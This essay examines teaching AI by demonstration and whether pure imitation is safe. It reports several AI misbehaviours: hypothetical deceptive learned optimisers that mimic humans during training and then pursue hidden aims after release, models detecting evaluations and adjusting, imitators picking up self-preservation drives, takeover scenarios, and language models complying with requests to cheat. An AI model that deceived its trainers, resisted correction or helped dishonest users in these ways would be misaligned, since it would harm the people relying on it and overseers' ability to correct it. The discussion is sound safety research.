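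A model can pick up a policy, such as a preference for risk, or a goal, such as a secret word. The teacher's reason for wanting either may stay private, as with the robot's trips to the depot.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reduce subliminal learning by penalising a student for drifting from its original behaviour early in training, then gradually removing the penalty. When students learned from worked maths solutions, the penalty cut the average increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The students kept most of their improvement at maths, gaining 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Paraphrasing the data was less reliable. The penalty doesn't necessarily protect the teacher, because it leaves the training data unchanged and an outsider who obtains the data can still search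 it for the teacher's prompt.

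## Teaching computer agents by recording a workflow

People can now teach an AI agent by demonstration without training it. A person records a task on their own computer, and a language model that can already use common software turns the recording into written instructions for an agent to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both call these instructions a skill. Passing on hidden traits is less of a concern with this method, since Cloud and colleagues' number lists had no effect on a model that was given them only in its prompt. But the instructions depend on the model's interpretation of what the person was doing.

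Suppose a clerk at the firm wants to hand over a Friday chore. The clerk downloads the depot's delivery report, deletes the cancelled deliveries, saves the file under that day's date and emails it to the finance director. The director wants the figures for the lease negotiations, but the clerk doesn't mention this.

### From a recording to a skill

OpenAI announced a feature called Record & Replay on June 18, 2026, in a post that Times of AI reproduced. It began in Codex, OpenAI's app for AI agents, and now also works in ChatGPT Work, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*. The user guide, OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, describes the process:

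1. The user reviews a suggested prompt, adds any helpful context and gives permission to record.
2. The user does the task on a Mac while Codex observes the actions and the window content it needs to learn the workflow.
3. When the user stops the recording, Codex inspects it and drafts a skill. The draft lists the steps and the information they depend on, describes the situations the skill is meant for, and gives a way to check that the task has worked.
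4. The user can ask for changes, then starts a new conversation and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the dates for a report.

The agent reads the skill as background for the task and can use a browser or a plug-in, if one is available, instead of repeating the recorded clicks.

Anthropic offers something similar in its Claude app for Mac. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a recording can last about ten minutes and captures the screen, clicks and typing, as well as speech unless the user mutes the microphone. Claude then proposes a new skill, or a change to an existing skill if the new one would overlap with it. The user can read the full text before saving or dismissing it, and can edit, share or delete a saved skill.

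Every Claude skill needs a name and a short description of what it does and when to use it, which Claude uses to decide when the skill applies. A behavioural clone could learn the Friday chore without either, but a skill has to include a written statement of the task. If the clerk doesn't provide one, the model writes it. Halbert's SmallStar filled such gaps with fixed defaults, whereas these systems make an informed guess.

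### What the advice to users concedes

OpenAI advises users to tell Codex their goal, and which inputs might vary, before they start recording. Afterwards they should add any "hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. Anthropic suggests talking through the task, because the screen can't show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options.

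Both companies are conceding that a recording leaves important questions open. If the clerk deletes three rows from the delivery report, the rule might be to remove cancelled deliveries, small ones, or those for a particular customer. The date in the file name might be the day of the recording or the last day the report covers. A capable model will often guess correctly by using knowledge of how offices work that isn't in the recording.

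The clerk can follow this advice without revealing the lease. "Send the finance director a list of completed deliveries every Friday" is enough of a goal for the agent to do the job. OpenAI's own examples, which include filing an expense and booking a parking space, are equally narrow. The clerk can also explain the rule for deleting rows without saying why the director wants the list.

Neither company's instructions include figures for how much a stated goal improves the finished skill. Narration may add little if people only describe their clicks. A user replying to OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* said that the audio is often just "I click here and then there", which is hard for both AI and humans to interpret.

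### How much a demonstration helps

Three research projects have measured whether agents do better with a demonstration. In *Work2Skill* (2026), an AI agent studies a recording and writes a skill, going back to the recording whenever its draft leaves something unclear. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, divides a demonstration into subtasks, each with a test for when it is complete. The agent sees detailed steps only for its current subtask and can depart from them if the live screen looks different. In *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model annotates each recorded action with what was on screen, what the person seemed to intend, what they did and what should happen next.

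The table shows how often agents completed a task in full. OSWorld is a widely used set of tasks in real desktop software.

| System | Agent's model | Tasks | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Work2Skill* | GPT-5.5 | 64 office and everyday tasks | 23.4% | 48.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 64 | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | Altered versions of the 64 | 37.5% | 46.9% |
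| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Altered versions of the 64 | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 286 OSWorld tasks | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 286 | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| *UI-Mate* | UI-Mate-27B | 33 office tasks using several apps | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30 OSWorld tasks | 36.7% | 63.3% |

In most of the Work2Skill rows, the agent repeated the task a person had recorded. The altered versions are a better test of what it learned, because they changed details such as a flight's destination, date and seat preference. Both models still improved on these by 9.4 percentage points, or six tasks out of 64. Opus 4.8 gained very little on the OSWorld tasks, most of which it could already do. Demonstrations may therefore be most useful for showing how a particular person or office works, which a model can't learn from general knowledge of the software.

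UI-Mate's 33 demonstrations were successful runs of the same tasks by a stronger AI agent, which human annotators then tidied up, rather than recordings of people at work. Human recordings were used in a separate set of ten long tasks, mostly building simple games, where the average score rose from 76.8% to 81.2%. The paper also reports a rise from 40.3% to 65.8% on 30 OSWorld tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks that UI-Mate failed without help and a stronger agent could do. Even then, scores fell on four of them. The team has collected 45 human recordings of tasks related but not identical to the test tasks, and hasn't yet published overall results for them.

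For ShowUI-Aloha, a person demonstrated a modified version of each task, with different file names for example, so that the agent couldn't just copy the demonstration. The system completed 217 of 361 OSWorld tasks, or 60.1%. The best agent without demonstrations in the paper's comparison scored 56.4%, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests and scoring differed. Their 30-task experiment is a fairer comparison because it changed only whether the agent had a demonstration. The agent completed 19 tasks with one and 11 without.

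One of UI-Mate's game-building tasks shows what a demonstration can add to an instruction. The agent had to set which bullet a game character fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right bullet but attached it to one copy of the character in one level instead of to the character's reusable template. The two operations look almost identical on screen, and the agent wrongly concluded that it had finished. With the demonstration, it opened the template and made the change there.

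A badly interpreted demonstration can also make an agent perform worse. *Work2Skill* compared its skills with guidance that an adapted version of ShowUI-Aloha produced from the same recordings. Opus 4.8 completed 34.4% of the 64 tasks with that guidance and 42.2% with no guidance.

All three projects gave the agent a written instruction as well as the demonstration, and in Work2Skill the model that wrote the skill also had the instruction. The results therefore measure how much a demonstration adds to a written instruction. None of the experiments tested an agent that had a recording but no statement of the task.

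### Working out the intent from a recording

An agent without an instruction would have to work out the task itself. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models small enough to run on a phone or in a browser can do this. One model summarises each step from the screenshots and actions, and a second combines the summaries into a sentence about what the user wanted. The first model tends to speculate about motives, so the researchers gave it a separate field for speculation and discarded what it wrote there.

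To score a description, the researchers broke it into facts, such as that the user was booking a flight, that it was to Los Angeles and that it was on a Friday. On recordings of people using websites, 81% of the facts in the small model's descriptions were correct, and the descriptions included 75% of the facts in the true intent. Its combined score was 0.752, slightly higher than the 0.730 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. On phone recordings, the two were about equal, with the small model at 0.630 and Gemini at 0.634.

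People don't always agree on the intent behind a recording. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omri Berkovitch and others in which different people's descriptions of the intent matched for 80% of web recordings and 76% of phone recordings. The same actions can have several motives, so someone might choose a flight for its price or its departure time. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating human agreement as a practical upper limit for models, though it isn't measured on the same scale as their own fact-by-fact scores.

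A recording doesn't always show what the person meant to do. One person in the phone data was supposed to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there were none. The recording shows only a search, so a viewer couldn't tell that the goal was to delete emails. When experts wrote new descriptions of 100 phone recordings based on what was visible, the small model's score rose from 0.596 to 0.701. Part of its apparent error had come from original descriptions that included details the recordings didn't show.

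*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 67.5 hours of recordings of 54 beginners thinking aloud as they used programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The researchers used the narration to establish what each person was trying to do at a given moment, such as making a progress bar, and then removed the sound. Models saw 32 frames from a short segment and picked the person's immediate goal from four options. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 65.4% on a stricter measure, which required it to prefer the right answer to each wrong one in separate comparisons.

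GUIDE also tested whether knowing a person's intent makes an assistant more useful. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pick the kind of help a person needed, it was right 55.0% of the time from the video alone. Its accuracy rose to 62.2% when the researchers told it the person's state, such as exploring or frustrated, and to 82.8% when they also told it the person's immediate goal. Some of the improvement may be due to the researchers using the narration to help determine both the goals and the correct answers about help.

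*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied people using their own phones for their own purposes. A smartphone manufacturer logged the activity of 90 volunteers for two months and asked them to briefly state their intention when they switched apps. Models then divided the stream of actions into separate intentions and described each one. A similarity score compared these descriptions with the users' own, with 1 meaning a complete match. The best commercial model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.32, and small models fine-tuned by the researchers reached 0.50. But the fine-tuned models' wording also became much closer to the users', so some of the gain may come from learning how people phrased their answers.

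Most of the models in these tests are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better. They would still face limits that come from the recordings, as when a search finds nothing to delete.

### Tasks, preferences and purposes

A test of whether a model can infer "the goal" may mean different things by it. The clerk's recording involves at least three:

| What an observer might infer | In the Friday chore | Do the tests measure it? |
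|---|---|---|
| The immediate task | Send the director a list of completed deliveries | Yes, in all three studies of intent |
| Standing preferences | Always leave out cancelled deliveries and put the date in the file name | Only indirectly |
| The ultimate purpose | Prepare for the lease negotiations | No |

The studies define intent narrowly. Yan and colleagues define an intention as a single objective behind one continuous stretch of activity, and give the example of ordering a Starbucks latte without ice through a particular app. The definition excludes the person's reason for wanting coffee. GUIDE's goals are even narrower because each covers only one moment in a longer task.

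Most of the participants also had no purpose beyond the written instruction, because the web and phone recordings that Cohen and colleagues used show people carrying out tasks that researchers had given them. Neither a high nor a low score on these tests therefore shows whether a model could discover the lease. As with the robot's reward, several purposes could lead to the same recording, but an observer who knows that the depot's lease is about to expire has a good chance of guessing the right one.

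Preferences are hard to infer from a single recording because a habit looks the same as a one-off choice. The clerk may leave out cancelled deliveries every week, or only this week because the director asked. With more history, a model can look for patterns. In one Act2Intention test, models predict what a user will do next from a list of their past intentions, the time and a profile based on their behaviour. Similarity scores reached 0.36 for commercial models and 0.42 after fine-tuning. The test partly covers habits, but it doesn't check whether the model can state the preference behind them.

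The experiments on task completion also test preferences indirectly. In one example from *Work2Skill*, the agent had to book a restaurant for ten people and deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming. The skill included instructions to recheck details that might reset as the agent moved between pages, and to confirm the booking last. The agent met all eight requirements, while agents with guidance from the two competing methods scored 55 out of 100. Rules like these matter to the result but are easy to leave out of an instruction, and an agent can follow them without knowing what the dinner is for.

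### What else a recording exposes

The agent might learn about the lease without having to infer it. An email from the firm's lawyer could appear in the corner of the screen, or the clerk might save the report in a folder called "Lease negotiations". The ShowUI-Aloha recorder logs every key press, its time and the title of the active window, which often includes a file name. Anthropic warns that a recording includes everything on the screen and anything the user says, and advises closing other files, apps and conversations first. OpenAI recommends using realistic inputs without secrets or sensitive data, and suggests stopping the recording as soon as the workflow is complete.

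Removing sensitive data from a recording afterwards can make it less useful. In Work2Skill, withholding the keystroke record and the labels added to the screenshots cut GPT-5.5's success rate on the 64 tasks from 48.4% to 26.6%, only slightly above its 23.4% with no skill. It may be better to prepare a safe version of the task in advance. The clerk could record the chore using a made-up delivery report with the same layout as the real one.

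Details from the recording can also end up in the skill. Work2Skill instructs its writing agent to replace specific inputs with general descriptions, but the skill could still include a customer's name or the model's guess about why the clerk was doing the task. Anyone who receives the skill can then read that information. The user therefore needs to check the text for unwanted explanations as well as missing steps.

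But a written skill also lets the firm limit what it hands over. It can make the recording on its own computers, remove anything sensitive from the skill, and give only the text to a contractor's agent. In the Work2Skill tests, the agents doing the tasks never saw the recordings, and a skill could help a model other than the one that wrote it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, completed 6.3% of the 64 tasks without help, 12.5% with skills it had written itself, and 14.1% with skills written by GPT-5.5.

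The company that processes the recording still sees more than the finished skill contains. Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio, but it saves screenshots in the task where Claude built the skill. Deleting the task removes them. The page doesn't address whether Anthropic can use the screenshots for training.

OpenAI's guide to Record & Replay gives no retention period for recordings. The feature depends on another one that lets Codex see and operate apps, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* states that a user's ChatGPT data controls apply to everything Codex processes, including screenshots. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. *How is data retained in the macOS app?* states that screenshots in the ChatGPT app for Mac follow the same retention rules as on the web. These are general policies,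 not specific to recordings, so a firm with confidential material on screen should check how they apply before recording.

Record & Replay captures only what happens between when the user starts and stops recording. Chronicle, an optional preview feature in the same app, uses screen captures to build memories that give Codex context for later requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* reports that users can pause Chronicle while they work on sensitive material. Someone who forgets to pause it could expose far more than a ten-minute demonstration would.

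A firm can avoid sending its screens to either company by running a model itself. *UI-Mate* includes an app that records demonstrations and works with any compatible model, including a 9-billion-parameter version of UI-Mate that runs on a single Mac. On the Mac, each step takes 10 to 20 seconds, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for the 27-billion-parameter version on a server with eight graphics processors. The smaller model is also less capable. It completed 34% of 100 office tasks without demonstrations, while the larger one completed 41%.

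## Whether a learner without the goal is safer

If a skill doesn't mention the lease, an agent working from it can't tell anyone about the lease. Some AI safety researchers see a larger advantage in copying. They are concerned with what the learner might do to the world rather than what it might reveal about its teacher, and they argue that a very capable system that only imitates people is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that pursues a goal.

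### The argument for copying

The argument has four premises:

1. A learner that only copies has no stated objective, so it can't score highly on a badly written one by doing something its designers didn't want.
2. If it copies well, it does roughly what a person would do in the same situation.
3. What people do in those situations isn't catastrophic.
4. The learner can copy people without a correct theory of what they value.

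For example, a robot that earns a reward for each parcel it picks up might learn to drop parcels and pick them up again. A clone of the firm's teacher would do this only if the teacher did. The firm also doesn't have to decide how many parcels are worth a near miss with someone in the corridor, because the teacher's driving already balances the two.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "act-based agents" for imitation learners and two similar designs. An imitation learner does what its user would tell it to do, an approval-directed agent does what the user would most approve of, and a narrow value learner does what the user would prefer. All three follow the user's short-term wishes instead of working towards a distant goal.

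Christiano's main argument for act-based agents is that they tolerate errors. Even a system with only a vague understanding of people can predict that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. A system with smaller misunderstandings would probably still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, so the user could correct it. But act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thinks this is manageable if a user with help from other AI systems can evaluate in a few days what the agent decides in seconds.

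Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training it to imitate accurately makes that outcome less likely. They are much more worried about long-term planning systems, which designers train to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible.

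*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) supports part of this case with a proof about an imitator that can hand control back to the demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator in control, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing. The imitator also needs help less and less often. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, but the theorem doesn't protect against harm that the demonstrator would probably have done anyway.

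### Copying a planner and getting its goals wrong

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, questions whether a learner that copies people's decisions will keep doing what people would do. Those decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner should learn something like the planning process behind them. But it probably won't recover that process exactly, and a planner with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous. In Krueger's example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead, and the learner infers the same kind of planning without the limit.

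Suppose a scheme costs 1 a day for 20 days and then earns 3 a day. A person who looks 10 days ahead sees a loss of 10 and rejects the scheme, while a planner that looks 100 days ahead calculates a gain of 220 and accepts it. If every decision in the recordings earned its return within 10 days, a 10-day planner and a 100-day planner could fit them equally well, however many recordings there were.

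Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is. The errors might be harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion from 2019, Michael Cohen first replied that human-like planning towards roughly human goals is nothing like trying to take over the world. Krueger answered that the concern was superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe than human planning with all its limits. Cohen then argued that the recordings would quickly rule out a superhuman planner, because for most goals such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly extreme, and the people in the recordings don't.

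The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose a learner initially considers the unlimited planner 1,000 times as plausible as the limited one. Each time it sees a choice that the limited planner would make 90% of the time and the unlimited planner 10% of the time, the odds shift toward the limited planner by a factor of nine. After four such choices, the limited planner is more plausible. But this works only if the recordings include choices on which the two planners differ.

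Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument, but was thinking of neural networks, which don't weigh every hypothesis in this way. A network might discover planning first and learn about human limits later, with a dangerous period in between. In their later paper, Cohen and Hutter add that a learner has to explain its whole dataset, so it would be needlessly complicated to suppose that people have human limits in most contexts but plan perfectly in a few. Cohen and Hutter also expect an advanced learner to correct an explanation when a small change would make it fit better.

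Researchers could look for Krueger's dangerous period by training networks to copy a simulated planner with a known limit on how far ahead it plans. At intervals during training, they would offer the networks schemes whose benefits come after that limit. If the networks went through a stage of accepting these schemes, the researchers would then need to find out whether it ended before anyone used the networks.

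### Predicting people and outthinking them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply the primes 59 and 61 and write down 3,599 followed by the two primes. A system that sees 3,599 and has to predict the next number must factor it, which would be far harder with larger primes. The system also has to predict people's mistakes. An actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes isn't necessarily as error-prone as they are. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if systems trained on this task thought the way people do.

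This challenges the idea that a system that behaves like a person has only a person's abilities. Some commenters objected that a difficult training task doesn't show what the trained system is like. Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower reading that this kind of training doesn't guarantee a system will stop at human ability.

Greater ability is dangerous only if the system uses it for something harmful. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct two arguments by Yudkowsky for why it might. The first, from 2008, is that good prediction requires choices about where to direct attention. The part of the system that makes those choices aims at accuracy, and control over humanity would help it achieve that, as it would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs to model only how its choices affect the current calculation. Those choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation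 before it finished, so a model that includes such effects is more complicated and predicts no better.

The second argument, from 2023, is that a system that can simulate a person planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. A system might simulate an engineer who arranges by email for a factory to build computers, but nothing gets built unless someone sends the emails. This reply is less reassuring for an agent with a real email account, because the agent may send whatever it predicts the engineer would send. Its safety then depends on how accurate that prediction is.

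*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes another way that prediction could lead to harmful goals. Training rewards a language model for thinking ahead when this improves its predictions, such as when it predicts the next move in a chess game. A model that learns to predict people or systems that seek power can also reproduce that behavior.

One test would be to have a strong system imitate a weak chess player in unfamiliar positions. If the system keeps making the kinds of mistakes the player would make, it is using its extra ability only for prediction. If it starts winning, that ability has begun to affect how it plays.

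### Hidden aims that survive training

In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and others argued that a trained system could contain a deceptive learned optimiser, a part that plans towards an aim of its own. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitation learners, this part understands that it is in training, behaves like a person so that training won't change it, and pursues its own aim after release. If this is possible, good copying during training isn't evidence of good copying afterwards.

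Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, an optimiser that arises inside an imitator exists only because it helps with prediction. It has no need to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, or that its world will continue after the current calculation, because those beliefs don't help it predict.

Second, a system with a hidden optimiser must also contain something that works out what a person would do. The optimiser's only useful job during training is to approve the result, which Cohen and Hutter consider trivial. Because training adjusts the system to predict better, it should gradually remove the machinery for scheming or put it to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. They also point out that the original examples involved reinforcement learning, and that a conclusion about one kind of training may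 not apply to another.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. This makes the necessary beliefs seem less far-fetched, though many of these systems were trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. A more direct test would be to give a model a hidden aim, continue training it only on human recordings, and measure whether the aim fades.

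### Whether human conduct is safe enough

Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of Cohen and Hutter's paper in a forum post also called *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. In the comments, Matthew Barnett questioned the premise that human conduct is safe. He argued that people may have failed to take control of humanity only because none of them could, so their past behavior is weak evidence of what a much more powerful imitator would do. Grilo replied that most people who already had plenty of wealth wouldn't take big risks to gain more, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett expected that at least 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and thought that imitators are probably safe because they won't be extremely powerful. Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people want humanity to die out, so it matters whom a system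 imitates.

Barnett's objection also weakens Cohen's reply to Krueger. The fact that people haven't taken over the world is evidence against a power-hungry planner only if they had the chance. Their everyday choices are still evidence against one, because such a planner would use its free time to gain influence, and most people don't. Experiments that gave people or their imitators unusual power in a simulation might provide more evidence, although people may behave differently when nothing real is at stake.

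Bengio and colleagues suggest that models trained to imitate human text may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They propose a system that predicts what people will do without acting in their place. It estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never uses the effects of its own answers. They call this predictor disinterested because it has no preference about the effects of its predictions. Any planning happens in separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor screens that code's output.

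### Systems that do more than copy

The case for copying doesn't fully cover today's leading language models. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe them as reinforcement learning agents penalized for straying from a predictive model. Ryan Carey raised a similar issue about act-based agents, which lose a quantilizer's protection if they search for the best option instead of sampling from what people do.

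Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that imitators aren't ruthless by default and attributes nearly all of language models' abilities to imitation. But Byrnes thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) will require a search for whatever achieves an objective, and expects such a search to make a system ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. To build up new science, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep, and that selection process would gradually matter more than what they first learned from people. Commenters replied that reinforcement learning already plays a growing part in training, and that a perfect copy of human inventors would keep inventing. Copying could therefore be safe in principle, but developers could still move on to methods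 that produce more capable systems.

In the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion, another participant argued that a safe imitation must model people in great detail, while a dangerous goal-seeking system might manage with a rougher model. Developers might then build the dangerous system first. Cohen thought the difference in detail might be small, because a system would need an accurate model of human strategy to take over the world.

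### The case for inferring the goal

Other researchers want a delegate to work out the goal and remain uncertain about it, like the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game.

This uncertainty can give a robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the next trip will gain the firm 10 and a 40% chance that it will lose the firm 20. Going loses 2 on average, and staying put gains nothing. If the robot can ask someone who knows, it will go only when the trip is worthwhile and gain 6 on average. A robot that was certain of the gain would expect no benefit from asking.

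*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* (2025) considers agents that should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. According to the paper, these agents must be able to reason under uncertainty, and their preferences must leave some options unranked and put some considerations beyond any trade-off.

A plain clone can't detect when the task has stopped serving its purpose. If the firm gives up the depot, the clone's teacher will stop the trips, but the clone will keep choosing the depot 80% of the time. Even a copier that asks for help in unfamiliar situations may not ask, because the route looks the same as before.

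The law deals with a similar problem among people. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that someone who acts for another person owes that person a duty of loyalty because nobody can state every wish in advance. An employee who knew only that the trips were for the firm's benefit might see movers emptying the depot and ask whether to continue. The firm could give its robot a rule to stop the trips if the firm moves out, without mentioning the negotiations.

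But the robot can also infer the wrong goal. Its recordings fit both a reward for being at the depot and a reward for leaving it, and if it chose the wrong one, it could work against the firm in a new building. Staying uncertain between the two helps only if the robot can ask someone who knows which is right.

### Safety for the teacher and for everyone else

A learner can also cause harm by doing exactly what its teacher wants. Suppose a burglar teaches a robot to make regular trips to the depot so that its camera records when the guards change shift. The trips could look just like the firm's. A robot that doesn't know the trips are for a burglary can't refuse to help with it, and keeping the goal out of the robot's memory would protect the burglar from the police just as it protects the firm from the contractor's engineers.

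Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses a closely related case in which people are the uninformed delegates. The mastermind in a heist film may be the only one who knows the whole plan, and Krook argues that an AI agent could play this role by hiring people online. On the platform RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of Soho House Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Someone who took a job like this might not be able to tell whether it was part of a larger plan.

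Under the innocent agent principle, the hired person's liability probably depends on what they knew. The AI agent can't have criminal intent in law, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and creating separate offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards.

Teachers may also behave worse when they don't have to state what they want. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people reported die rolls for money, with higher rolls paying more. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. Those who taught the machine by example chose a set of sample reports that was honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes.

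| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The researchers had predicted more cheating with the examples and the dial because both let people get a machine to cheat without telling it how. But people who set a broad goal cheated even more than those who chose examples. Requiring teachers to state a goal therefore won't necessarily make them more honest, because a vague goal can also hide their intentions.

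In a later experiment, people gave written instructions to human or machine agents. The human agents often refused requests to cheat fully, even though they could earn money by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Explicitly forbidding false reports reduced compliance. These models are old, so current ones may respond differently.

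All of these agents could read what they had to do. Neither Krook nor Köbis and colleagues studied a machine that learns by demonstration from a teacher with a secret purpose. But it is reasonable to infer that training machines to refuse harmful requests won't help much if the learner sees only harmless actions.

Constraints solve part of the problem, since a robot can refuse to enter a locked room whatever its teacher wants. But it could still record the guards from a public corridor, and a teacher could divide the work among several robots so that no robot's share looks suspicious. The contractor could therefore require the firm to explain its purpose to an independent auditor before the robot starts work. The auditor could keep the lease secret from the landlord and the contractor's engineers, and could turn down a job that the robot cannot tell it should refuse.
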